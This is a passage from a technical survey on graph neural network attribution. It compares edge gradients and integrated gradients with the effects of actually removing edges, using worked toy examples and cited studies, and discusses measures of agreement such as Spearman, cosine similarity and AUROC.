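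The toy citation graph shows how much the position matters. Its attention weights are again 0.2 for A itself, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C.

| Edge | Model | Gradient, gate after | Gradient, gate before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | GCN | 0.408 | 0.183 |
| C–D | GCN | 0 | −0.056 |
| A–B | attention | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Di Mauro and colleagues build both versions of the gate. The gate after normalisation corresponds to message suppression, and the gate before it corresponds to structural deletion. The gradient need not match the removal effect exactly. Structural deletion of A–B has an effect of 0.333 in the GCN and 0.2 in the attention model, about twice the gradient in each case, because the coefficients are nonlinear functions of the gate.

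### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients (IG), which averages the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and the score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

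For edge gates, the baseline is usually 0 for every gate and the input is 1. The factor in front is then 1, and all gates open together as $t$ rises. In the chain, setting $a = b = t$ gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_{PQ} = \int_0^1 (4 + 6t)\,dt = 7, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_{QR} = \int_0^1 4t\,dt = 2.$$

For node features, the same formula gives one score per feature, which a researcher can add up over the features of a node.

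The baseline should stand for the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image models and a zero vector for text, and say that most networks have a baseline with a prediction near zero. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for molecules, sets all node and edge features to zero, on the grounds that all its models then predict that the target pattern is absent. Zeroing a bond's features removes its recorded type, but the bond can still carry messages, so this is different from closing its gate.

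A graph model still has the node features when every edge gate is closed. For example, a paper in Cora without links still has its keywords, which may be enough to classify it. The baseline output may then be close to the output on the intact graph, so the baseline isn't neutral.

Two recent papers change the starting point or the path. *NICE* (2026) starts from messages corrupted with noise and integrates the gradient as it partly restores the clean messages, so no edge starts out missing. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) objects to scaling the features up from zero, arguing that a discrete graph contains no straight line. It instead accumulates gradients along the shortest paths between a base node and the node to be explained. The usual integral can still be computed because the model accepts fractional features, but its intermediate inputs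 are odd, such as a paper with a value of 0.5 for whether it contains the word "neural".

A computer replaces the integral with an average over $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_e \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial g_e}\Big(\frac{k}{m},\dots,\frac{k}{m}\Big).$$

Ten steps in the chain give 7.3 and 2.2 instead of 7 and 2, and a hundred steps give 7.03 and 2.02. Trained networks can need many more. Di Mauro and colleagues started with 100 steps, or 400 for GATv2, and doubled the number until the scores passed a numerical check on eight validation graphs. Their models ended up using between 100 and 6,400 steps.

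### What completeness guarantees

The numerical check relies on a property called completeness. The IG scores of all inputs add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_e \mathrm{IG}_e = f(\mathbf 1) - f(\mathbf 0).$$

In the chain, the edge scores of 7 and 2 sum to 9, which equals the output's rise from 1 with no edges to 10 with both. Di Mauro and colleagues accepted a relative error of less than 5% in such sums. When a GCN node has no edges left, its own vector gets full weight if the degrees change with the gates, and less if they don't. The two gate positions therefore have different endpoints, and each needs its own check. Di Mauro and colleagues score an undirected bond by adding the scores of its two arcs, which leaves the total unchanged.

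Completeness does not guarantee that any single score is right or that the scores are in the right order, as Di Mauro and colleagues also say. The chain's scores of 7 and 2 satisfy completeness exactly, yet both are below the corresponding removal effects of 9 and 4. Scores of 2 and 7 would also satisfy it and would reverse the ranking. Removal effects generally violate completeness. In the chain they add up to 13, because the contribution that needs both edges is lost when either edge is removed, so it is counted twice.

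The exception is when the baseline differs from the input in a single gate, because completeness then makes that gate's score equal the removal effect. Opening only $a$ while $b$ stays at 1 gives the correct 9 for P–Q, but this requires a separate path for every edge, which takes more computation than removing the edge.

IG also satisfies several other formal requirements, such as giving identical scores to two networks that compute the same function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of such axioms single out IG on a straight path, but that each set fixes the type of method and the path in advance. So the axioms don't show that a path on which all edges appear together is the right one for predicting the effect of removing one edge.

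### Difficulties with IG on edges

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) describes three difficulties with IG on edges. The paper introduces GraphMask, a method that learns which messages a model does not need, and compares it with IG. For IG, it uses a separate gate for each message in each layer and a baseline of zero.

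One difficulty is that edges in the upper layers are only partly present along most of the path. Messages from lower layers have to pass through these half-open gates, which disturbs their gradients. Another follows from it: IG systematically underestimates information that travels across many edges. Suppose that a message adds 6 to the output after crossing $k$ different edges, so that its contribution is $6g_1g_2\cdots g_k$. Removing any of these edges loses the whole 6, but each edge's IG score is

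$$\int_0^1 6t^{k-1}\,dt = \frac{6}{k}.$$

An edge from a direct neighbour would score 6, and each edge on a three-step path would score 2, although removing any one of these edges has the same effect.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues saw signs of this in a three-layer model that answers questions from a set of documents. Its nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities. They compared each layer's share of the total IG score with the model's accuracy after dropping all the edges in that layer. The full model's accuracy was 59.0%.

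| Layer | Share of IG score | Accuracy without its edges |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 11.3% | 33.1% |
| Middle | 33.0% | 41.6% |
| Top | 55.7% | 52.0% |

The bottom layer had the lowest share of the IG score, but removing it reduced accuracy the most. This is good evidence against comparing IG scores between layers. It is weaker evidence about single edges, because the test removes a whole layer and measures accuracy over many questions. The ranking of edges within a layer could still be reasonable. Using one gate for all layers would not fix this, since an edge far from the target mostly acts through the lower layers.

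The remaining difficulty is the zero baseline. A node that receives zeros from most of its neighbours resembles a node with few neighbours, and a model trained on well-connected graphs may be unstable on such nodes. GraphMask avoids this problem by replacing a dropped message with a learned vector.

IG did better on a synthetic task without these problems. Each graph was a star with 6 to 12 coloured edges, and a one-layer model had to decide whether one given colour was more frequent than another. One layer cannot contain long paths, and the model had seen stars of different sizes in training. IG identified 93.5% of the edges with the two relevant colours, and 88.3% of the edges it selected were correct. Schlichtkrull and colleagues attribute the errors to the scores, whose size varied so much with the number of edges that no single cut-off worked for all graphs. Ranking edges within one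 graph would not need a common cut-off.

### A working implementation

The StellarGraph programming notebook *Interpreting nodes and edges with saliency maps in GCN* calculates IG scores and removal effects for one target paper in Cora. Its two-layer GCN, trained on 140 labelled papers, reaches a test accuracy of 80% and gives the target's predicted class a probability of 0.57. There are 202 papers within two steps of the target, counting the target itself, and 210 arcs and self-loops can affect its prediction.

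The notebook integrates gradients in 50 steps for both nodes and links. For nodes, it starts from all-zero features and takes the signed sum of the feature scores. For links, it starts from an all-zero connection matrix. Exactly 202 nodes and 210 matrix entries receive nonzero scores, which confirms that those outside the neighbourhood score zero.

The notebook then sets each node's features to zero in turn, and afterwards does the same to one matrix entry for each link. It records how each change affects the predicted class's probability. The nodes keep their edges, and each matrix entry covers only one direction of a link, so this is not full removal, although the notebook describes it as removing nodes and links. Zeroing an entry suppresses a message but leaves the degree coefficients unchanged, because the program computes them before the matrix enters the model. IG varies the same features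 and matrix entries, so the comparison is consistent.

StellarGraph concludes that the two sets of scores are "quite consistent", but it bases this on two pictures of a single case and doesn't measure agreement. The code also has faults that affect how the results should be interpreted. It takes the ten "most important" links from the end of a descending ranking, so it lists the ten with the lowest scores. It also looks up the signs of the nodes under the wrong index when it draws the removal effects. The largest node score is 10.03. Because the output is a probability, completeness allows a score that large only if large negative scores offset it. A missing division by the 50 steps could explain the score, and would not change the ranking. Comparing the sum of the scores with the difference between the two endpoint outputs would settle the question.

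### Cost compared with exhaustive removal

The plain gradient needs one forward and one backward pass per case, and IG repeats both at every step. The table compares both methods with exhaustive removal for the notebook's 210 entries and for a molecule with 30 bonds (60 arcs). It takes the range of IG steps from the study by Di Mauro and colleagues.

| Method | Passes in general | Paper in Cora | Molecule |
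|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| IG with $m$ steps | $2m$ | 100 | 200 to 12,800 |
| Removal of $N$ arcs | $N + 1$ | 211 | 61 |

StellarGraph lists scalability as the main benefit of IG, but in its own example IG saves only about half the passes, and a backward pass usually takes longer than a forward one. With $m$ steps, IG takes less computation than removal only when a case has more than about $2m$ elements. The largest graphs that Di Mauro and colleagues explained had up to 4,000 arcs. At that size, IG with 100 steps would save a great deal of computation, but with 6,400 steps it would take three times as much as removing every arc. For a small molecule, removing every bond is exact and takes less computation than IG, so only the plain gradient saves computation.

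## When a gradient predicts the effect of a removal

Removing an edge takes its gate from 1 to 0, while the edge gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as the gate starts to close. The gradient predicts the effect of the removal exactly if that rate stays constant from 1 to 0, as it does in some simple models. In other models, the size of the error depends on how the rate changes as the gate closes.

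### The gradient as a first-order estimate

Let $F(g)$ be the output when one edge has the gate value $g$ and all other gates stay at 1. The removal effect is $F(1) - F(0)$. A Taylor expansion, which estimates a function at one point from its derivatives at another, gives

$$F(1) - F(0) = F'(1) - \tfrac{1}{2}F''(1) + \tfrac{1}{6}F'''(1) - \dots$$

The first term on the right is the edge gradient, and the remaining terms make up its error. For a smooth function, the error also has an exact form:

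$$F'(1) - \big[F(1) - F(0)\big] = \int_0^1 g\,F''(g)\,dg.$$

The gradient equals the removal effect if the second derivative $F''$ is zero everywhere between 0 and 1. The gradient is higher than the effect if $F''$ is positive throughout this range, and lower if it is negative. In the chain P, Q, R, the output as a function of the gate on P–Q is $1 + 8a + a^2$. Here $F''$ is 2 everywhere, so the integral of $aF''(a)$ from 0 to 1 is 1, which is the difference between the gradient of 10 and the removal effect of 9.

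Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the same expansion to study gradient estimates in language models. They propose a reliability score that compares the second term with the first. For a single gate it is

$$\tilde R = \frac{|F''(1)|}{2\,|F'(1)|}.$$

A score near 0 means the gradient is probably accurate, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The score for P–Q is 0.1, which in this case is exactly the relative error. In language models, Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from nonlinear operations later in the network. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A gate that multiplies a finished message is an extreme example, because the gated message is exactly proportional to the gate, so all the curvature comes from later operations.

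The score is less useful for checking edges one by one. Each edge needs its own second derivative, which takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass, while removing the edge takes one forward pass. The score also assumes that the output is smooth, which isn't true of networks with ReLU.

### One linear layer

He and colleagues begin their theory with a single layer that adds up messages and has no bias or nonlinearity. With a gate on each edge, the output at node $v$ is

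$$z_v = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} g_{uv}\,W x_u.$$

The derivative with respect to $g_{uv}$ is $W x_u$, and closing the gate subtracts exactly $W x_u$ from the sum, so the gradient equals the removal effect for every edge. IG gives the same value because the derivative is constant along the path. Removing two edges changes the output by the sum of their scores.

### Several linear layers

With more layers, a feature reaches the target along a walk, which is a route through the graph with one step per layer. A walk may return to a node or use an edge more than once. If each edge has a separate gate in each layer, the output of a linear model with $L$ layers is a sum over all walks that end at $v$:

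$$z_v = \sum_{(j_0,\dots,j_L = v)} g^{(1)}_{j_0 j_1} \cdots g^{(L)}_{j_{L-1} j_L}\; W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)} x_{j_0}.$$

Every walk takes exactly one step in layer $\ell$, so every term contains exactly one of that layer's gates. Proposition 4.4 of He and colleagues uses this fact to define the contribution of the edge from $i$ to $j$ in layer $\ell$:

$$C^{(\ell)}(i,j) = \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial g^{(\ell)}_{ij}} = \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial h_j^{(\ell)}}\, W^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad z_v = \sum_{(i,j)} C^{(\ell)}(i,j).$$

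From right to left, the factors are the vector that node $i$ has before the layer, the weights that turn it into a message to $j$, and the influence of $j$ on the final output. The first factor includes all walks that arrive at $i$, and the last includes all walks that continue from $j$. None of the three depends on the gate $g^{(\ell)}_{ij}$, because the vector at $i$ comes from earlier layers and the influence of $j$ comes from later ones. The derivative therefore stays constant as the gate closes, so the removal effect equals the gradient. In a linear GNN, layerwise edge gradients are thus equivalent to layerwise occlusion (Corollary 4.5).

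The proposition also implies that removing any number of edges from the same layer changes the output by the sum of their contributions. This does not extend to edges in different layers, because they can lie on the same walk, and the sum would then count that walk more than once.

The chain rule gives a similar formula for nonlinear networks, but the sum holds only for linear models, so the equality between gradients and removals does too.

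### Why a shared gate breaks the equality

Removing a citation or a bond closes its gate in all layers together. Even a linear model can then respond nonlinearly, as a path of three nodes, v–u–w, shows. The model has two layers that sum the neighbours' values, with no self-loops, and all weights and features are 1. Let $a$ be the gate on v–u and $b$ the gate on u–w, each shared by both layers and both directions. After the first layer, u has the value $a + b$. In the second layer, v receives this value through gate $a$, so the output at v is

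$$y = a(a + b) = a^2 + ab.$$

With both gates open, the output is 2. One unit comes from v's own feature, which travels to u and back, and the other comes from w.

| Score | v–u | u–w | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Edge gradient | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| IG, both gates together | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| IG, one gate at a time | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The gradient for v–u is $2a + b = 3$, although removing the edge can take away only the 2 units that exist. The walk from v to u and back uses the edge twice, and differentiating $a^2$ counts it twice. In general, if walks that use an edge exactly $k$ times contribute $c_k$ to the output of a linear model, then

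$$\text{gradient} = \sum_{k \ge 1} k\,c_k, \qquad \text{removal effect} = \sum_{k \ge 1} c_k.$$

The gradient-based estimate equals the actual effect of removing an edge if no walk uses that edge more than once. Deeper models have longer walks, which can repeat an edge more times, so the estimate can go wrong in more ways.

Separate gates for the two layers restore the equality. The output becomes $a_2(a_1 + b_1)$, where the subscripts number the layers.

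| Edge and layer | Gradient | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| v–u, layer 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v–u, layer 2 | 2 | 2 |
| u–w, layer 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u–w, layer 2 | 0 | 0 |

The layerwise effects for v–u add up to 3, but removing the edge from both layers lowers the output by only 2. The sum counts one walk twice, because that walk needs both $a_1$ and $a_2$ and closing either one cuts it. A researcher therefore cannot get the effect of a full removal by adding up layerwise scores, even when each score is exact.

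He and colleagues treat an undirected edge as two arcs with separate gates, which also corrects the error in this example. The walk from v to u and back uses each arc once, so sharing an arc's gate across the two layers causes no error. The error returns with a third layer. The output at v is still 2, but one of its two walks goes from u to v, back to u and to v again, using the arc from u to v twice. The gradient for that arc is 3, while its removal effect is 2.

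Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, conclude from these products of edges that first-order scores are unsuitable, so they score groups of edges instead. They prove that if a model has $L$ layers that are piecewise linear and have no biases, as with ReLU, its output splits exactly into contributions from "bags" of $L$ edges, in which an edge may occur more than once. In the example, the bag with v–u twice contributes 1, and so does the bag with v–u and u–w. For a linear model, the effect of removing an edge is the sum over all bags that contain it, which gives the correct values of 2 for v–u and 1 for u–w.

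Computing these contributions directly requires derivatives of order $L$. To avoid them, Schnake and colleagues give each layer its own copy of the graph, which reduces the calculation to a sequence of first derivatives. With ReLU, the bags still add up to the output, but sums of bags can differ from the removal effects because removing a node or edge can switch units on or off.

### Two paths for integrated gradients

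IG can also give the wrong removal effects in this example, depending on its path. Along the joint path, both gates rise from 0 to 1 together:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{vu} = \int_0^1 (2t + t)\,dt = 1.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_{uw} = \int_0^1 t\,dt = 0.5.$$

The scores add up to the output of 2, as completeness requires. As before, the joint path divides each walk's contribution equally among its steps, so v–u and u–w each get only half of the contribution from w.

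Along the single-edge path, only the gate of v–u rises while the other stays at 1:

$$\int_0^1 (2t + 1)\,dt = 2.$$

This equals the removal effect exactly, by completeness, because only one gate changes. The same calculation for u–w gives 1. This equality also holds for models with ReLU, because their output changes continuously with the gate and has a derivative at all but a few points.

The joint scores of 1.5 and 0.5 are half the gradients of 3 and 1. In an $L$-layer model that only sums gated messages, with ReLU but no biases, scaling all gates by $t$ multiplies each layer's values by a positive number and never switches a ReLU on or off. This scales the edge gradients by $t^{L-1}$, which integrates to $1/L$ along the path, so joint IG ranks the edges in the same order as the plain gradient, however many integration steps it uses. Biases and ungated self-loops break this proportionality.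 In the chain P, Q, R, where each node keeps its own value, the gradients were 10 and 4 and the IG scores were 7 and 2.

Research on attacks that change a graph's edges has used both paths. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, argue that IG accurately reflects the effect of changing an edge, and score edges for removal along the joint path from an empty graph. The v–u–w example shows that this can fail when edges depend on each other. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, instead vary a single edge's value and add up the gradients at several points between 0 and 1. They object that the usual method treats the gradient at the edge's current value as constant over the whole step.

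To save computation, Liu and colleagues move a batch of edges together and compute all their gradients in the same backward passes. This introduces no error if the edges do not affect each other. They point out that edges that share a node do affect each other's gradients in a two-layer model, but they expect this to be rare among candidates from the whole graph. Batching is less useful for explaining a single prediction, because all the edges lie in the same small neighbourhood and many share a node.

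### An exact result for node features

Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, prove a similar equality for node features. Their method averages absolute IG scores over representative nodes to find the features that matter for each class. If the logit is a linear function of the features, $f(x) = \sum_i a_i x_i + b$, then IG with a baseline of zero gives feature $i$ the score $a_i x_i$. Zeroing any set of features $T$ lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their scores:

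$$f(x) - f(x^{-T}) = \sum_{i \in T} \mathrm{IG}_i.$$

Sahoo and Mishra state that this holds for any GNN with a linear final layer, but their proof requires the whole model to be linear in the features. They acknowledge in a remark that the equality is only approximate for nonlinear models. A model that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and passes the result to a linear final layer is a counterexample. With both features at 1 and a final weight of 1, the output is 1 and each feature has an IG score of 0.5, but zeroing either one lowers the output by 1.

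A model that is linear in its features is not necessarily linear in its edges. In the example v–u–w, the output with open gates is the sum of the features of v and w, so the feature scores are exact, but the gradient for the edge v–u is not. The feature of u has a score of 0, and setting it to 0 does not change the output. Deleting the node u, however, would remove both contributions and lower the output to 0.

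### ReLU units that switch on or off

A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. If one edge brings the message $m$ to a unit and everything else adds up to $r$, the unit's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(r + gm)$. There are four possibilities.

| Rest, $r$ | Message, $m$ | Output with edge | Output without | Gradient | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
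| −2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is exact when the unit stays active or stays inactive. If the removal switches the unit, the gradient is too high by 2, the distance of $r$ from zero. A negative weight in a later layer would make it too low instead. The gradient is especially misleading in the third row, where the edge lowers the output by 2 but has the same gradient as an irrelevant edge. Wu and colleagues give a similar example for adding an input. The gradient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is 0 at $x = 0$, but raising $x$ to 1 raises the output by 1.

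A second-order correction would not help here because the second derivative at $g = 1$ is zero in all four rows. The reliability score therefore gives no warning in the second row and is undefined in the third, where the gradient is also zero. In both of these rows, the slope changes at $g = 2/3$.

A removal switches a unit only if the removed message is large enough to move the unit's input across zero. For an atom with two bonds, one message can easily make up half of the input. For a paper with fifty citation links, a typical message is a much smaller part, so a removal is likely to switch only units whose input is already close to zero.

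To extend their theory to ReLU networks, He and colleagues assume, as earlier theoretical work did, that each unit is active with the same probability $\rho$, independently of the others. The expected derivative through a unit is then $\rho$ times its weight. The expected output is the output of the same network without its ReLUs, multiplied by a constant that depends only on $\rho$ and the number of layers. The network is therefore linear in expectation, so layerwise gradients agree with layerwise removals in expectation.

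This assumption supports the equality only as an average over many random patterns of active units, whereas a trained model has one pattern for each input. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and an active unit would contribute 4 to the output, the expected contribution is 2, but the actual contribution is either 4 or 0. More importantly, the assumption makes a unit's activity independent of the messages it receives, which rules out the switching that causes the error. In the second row of the table, for example, the unit is active only because of the edge. The assumption also does not address gates shared across layers. In trained networks, He and colleagues found high similarity between layerwise gradients and removals, but this is an experimental result that does not follow from the assumption.

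### Saturated probabilities

The output functional can add curvature even if the rest of the model is linear. For a target class with margin $m$, the probability is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $p(1-p)$, which is tiny when the model is very confident. The table is for a model in which closing the gate lowers the margin at a constant rate, so a gradient of the margin would be exact.

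| Margin before and after removal | Gradient of the probability | Removal effect on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to −1 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 5 to 4.5 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 1 to 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0 to −6 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

In the first row, removing the edge reverses a very confident prediction, but the gradient predicts only about one eighteenth of the effect. In the last row, the gradient predicts a drop of 1.5 from a probability of 0.5, which is impossible.

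This error does not change the ranking of edges within one case, as the first two rows show, because all edges start from the same margin and the gradient multiplies their contributions by the same number. The ranking can change between cases. The edge in the first row has a lower gradient than the edge in the third, although removing it has almost seven times the effect. Taking both the gradient and the removal effect from the logit or the margin removes this error, but leaves any curvature from the earlier layers.

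### Attention and degree normalisation

A gate placed before the normalisation captures the change in the remaining coefficients only to first order. For one attention layer with fixed scores, the error has a simple form. Let $\alpha$ be the attention weight of the edge, $m$ its message and $\mu$ the weighted average of the other messages. Then

$$\text{removal effect} = \alpha(m - \mu), \qquad \text{gradient} = \alpha(1-\alpha)(m - \mu).$$

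The gradient has the correct sign but is only $1 - \alpha$ times the removal effect. In the toy citation graph, the edge from B had a weight of $\alpha = 0.5$, so its gradient of 0.1 was half the removal effect of 0.2. With a weight of 0.98, the gradient would be only 2% of the removal effect.

This can also distort the ranking. Suppose a node attends to only two neighbours, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their messages are 1 and 0. Removing the edges separately has effects of 0.9 and −0.1, but the gradients are 0.09 and −0.09. The gradients have the same absolute size, although one effect is nine times as large as the other. A plain average gives each of $n$ neighbours a weight of $1/n$, so its gradients are all too small by the same factor and the ranking is preserved.

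*AtP* reports the same problem in language models, where the gradient missed important components because attention weights were saturated. It recomputes the softmax exactly for each change and uses the gradient only for what comes afterwards. A GNN version would delete an edge from the softmax, calculate the new weights and multiply each change in weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. In a single linear attention layer, this gives the exact removal effect. With more layers it is an estimate, because the removal also changes the node vectors and therefore the attention scores in later layers.

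Degree normalisation in a GCN causes a milder error. If a node's degree, including its self-loop, is $d$, the coefficient on each neighbour's message contains the factor $1/\sqrt{d}$. Removing one of the node's edges raises the coefficients on the other neighbours' messages by a proportion that the gradient underestimates:

$$\text{actual increase} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{d-1}} - 1, \qquad \text{estimate from the gradient} = \frac{1}{2d}.$$

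For a paper with four links, about the average in Cora, $d$ is 5. Removing one link increases the factor $1/\sqrt{d}$ by 11.8%, while the gradient estimates 10%. The coefficient on the paper's own vector contains this factor twice and equals $1/d$, so it rises more. If the paper has a single link, removing it doubles this coefficient from 1/2 to 1, while the gradient estimates an increase of only 50%. The error is therefore largest at nodes with few neighbours and negligible at well-connected ones. These figures cover only the coefficients at one node. Removing an undirected edge also changes the degree at its other end, and in a deeper model both changes affect later layers.

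### Gradients with the wrong sign

Most of the errors above are in size, but a gradient can also have the opposite sign to the removal effect. This can happen on the path v–u–w with different features. If v has the feature −2 and w has the feature 3, the output is $-2a^2 + 3ab$, which is 1 with both gates open. The gradient for v–u is −1, so the edge appears to count against the prediction. But removing it lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of +1, so the edge supports the prediction.

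The gradient for v–u is $3 - 4a$ when $b$ is fixed at 1. It is negative near the open gate ($a = 1$), zero at $a = 0.75$, and positive below that. Slightly weakening the edge reduces v's negative contribution faster than w's positive one, but removing the edge eliminates both. If the gradient keeps the same sign from $a = 1$ to $a = 0$, the removal effect must have that sign too. Even if the sign changes along the way, the gradient at the open gate can still predict the right sign, because the effect depends on which part of the path contributes more.

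When two effects nearly cancel, even a small error in the gradient's estimate of one can change the sign of the total. *AtP* describes components whose direct effect on the output almost cancels their indirect effect through later layers. Suppose an edge adds 10 to the output by one route and subtracts 9.5 by another, so that removing it lowers the output by 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the negative part by 5%, its total is 0.025 and the edge seems unimportant. With an error of 10%, the total is −0.45 and the edge seems to oppose the prediction.

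He and colleagues varied the gates in trained models from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 to check how often edge gradients change sign. Only a small percentage changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. The sign of an edge gradient therefore usually predicts the sign of the removal effect when classifying a paper in Cora, but for a bond in a molecule it needs to be checked by removing the bond.

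## How agreement is measured within and across cases

For each case, the gradients and the removals each produce a list of numbers, with one entry per node or edge. Many measures can summarize the agreement between the two lists as a single number, and they can lead to different conclusions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that any two of three existing criteria for judging explanations can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. A researcher therefore has to choose a measure that fits the intended use of the scores.

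### Six edges and six measures

The table lists gradient scores and removal effects for an invented case with six edges. The ranks run from the highest signed value to the lowest.

| Edge | Gradient score | Removal effect | Rank by score | Rank by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | −5 | −5 | 6 | 6 |

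Let $s_i$ be the score of edge $i$, $r_i$ its removal effect, $d_i$ the difference between its two ranks and $n$ the number of edges. Three of the measures are

$$\text{Pearson} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(r_i - \bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2 \sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}}, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{\sum_i s_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2 \sum_i r_i^2}}, \qquad \text{Spearman} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

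The bars denote averages, and the Spearman formula holds when there are no ties. The other three measures count correct answers. Precision among the top $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring edges that are also among the $k$ edges with the largest effects. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen edge with a large effect has a higher score than a randomly chosen edge without one.

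| Measure | Question it answers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | Do scores and effects lie close to a rising straight line? | 0.87 |
| Spearman | Do scores and effects put the edges in the same order? | 0.60 |
| Cosine similarity | Are the effects close to a positive multiple of the scores? | 0.89 |
| Sign agreement | How many edges have the right sign? | 4 of 6 |
| Precision among the top 2 | How many of the two top-scoring edges have a top-two effect? | 1 of 2 |
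| AUROC for the top 2 | How often does an edge with a top-two effect outrank another edge? | 0.75 |

Pearson is high because edges 1 and 6 lie far from the average in both lists. These two edges contribute 129 to the sum in its numerator, and the other four together contribute −4, for a total of 125. Spearman weights all rank positions equally, and most of its drop below 1 comes from edge 2, which falls from second to fifth.

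Cosine similarity resembles Pearson correlation but doesn't subtract the averages. Adding 10 to every score would leave Pearson at 0.87 but lower the cosine to 0.63. Because it is sensitive to such shifts, cosine similarity suits removal effects, where zero means the removal didn't change the output. He and colleagues use it to compare methods whose scores have different scales, and graphs in which different shares of the edges matter.

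None of the six measures would change if every gradient were ten times too small. To check size as well, a researcher can average the squared differences between scores and effects, which gives 6.3 here. This average is a special case of infidelity, one of the criteria Shanklin and colleagues compare, in which each change to the input removes one node or edge.

### Signed or absolute values

The last two rows of the table use signed values, so the top edges are those that most support the prediction. Edges 1 and 4 have the highest signed effects, but the gradient ranks edge 2 above edge 4. By absolute value, edges 1 and 6 have the largest effects, and the gradient ranks both at the top. Precision and AUROC then rise to 1, and Spearman is 0.63.

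Signed values are suitable for finding which bonds made a molecule look mutagenic, and absolute values for finding which bonds mattered in either direction. If one of the methods gives scores with no sign, the comparison has to use absolute values. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which studies features inside the language model GPT-2, does this for one of its classifiers because the gradient score there has no sign. Absolute values hide sign errors, so a study with signed data should report both versions or add the sign agreement.

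### A long tail of near-zero effects

In many graphs, a few edges have large effects and most have almost none. Suppose that 5 out of 100 edges matter, and that a gradient score puts these five first and in the right order. The other 95 have tiny effects, which the gradient orders at random. Precision among the top 5 and AUROC are both 1, but the expected Spearman correlation is only 0.14. If a share $p$ of the edges matters, it is approximately

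$$\rho \approx 1 - (1-p)^3,$$

which gives 0.49 when a fifth of the edges matter. Pearson stays close to 1 because the tiny effects hardly enter its sums.

A low Spearman correlation alongside a high AUROC can result from misordered large effects as well as from the tail of small ones. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared gradient scores with exhaustive interventions in a model of the fruit fly's visual system, which has 604 classes of connections between cell types. When the scores assumed a different kind of removal from the one measured, the mean Spearman correlation was 0.13 and the AUROC for the 20 largest effects was 0.93. The correlation was also 0.13 among the connections with the 100 largest effects, so the scores ordered the large effects poorly too. Recalculating the Spearman correlation without the small effects is a simple way to distinguish the two causes.

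Precision among the top 20 was 0.49 in the same comparison. An AUROC of 0.93 means that, on average, about 40 of the other 584 connections (7%) score higher than a connection with a top-20 effect, which is enough to push it out of the top 20 scores. Precision is therefore the more useful measure for someone who plans to inspect only the 20 highest scores.

The choice of edges also affects the correlation. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of ten changes to a language model's internal state in each text, the five with the largest IG scores and five chosen at random. The median correlation was 0.58 in one model and 0.68 in another. With ten unsigned values, a score that only separated the five large effects from the five small ones, and ordered each group at random, would have an average correlation of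 0.76. The paper's scores have signs, so 0.76 is not a direct benchmark for its results, but it shows that such a selection can produce a much higher correlation than the full list would.

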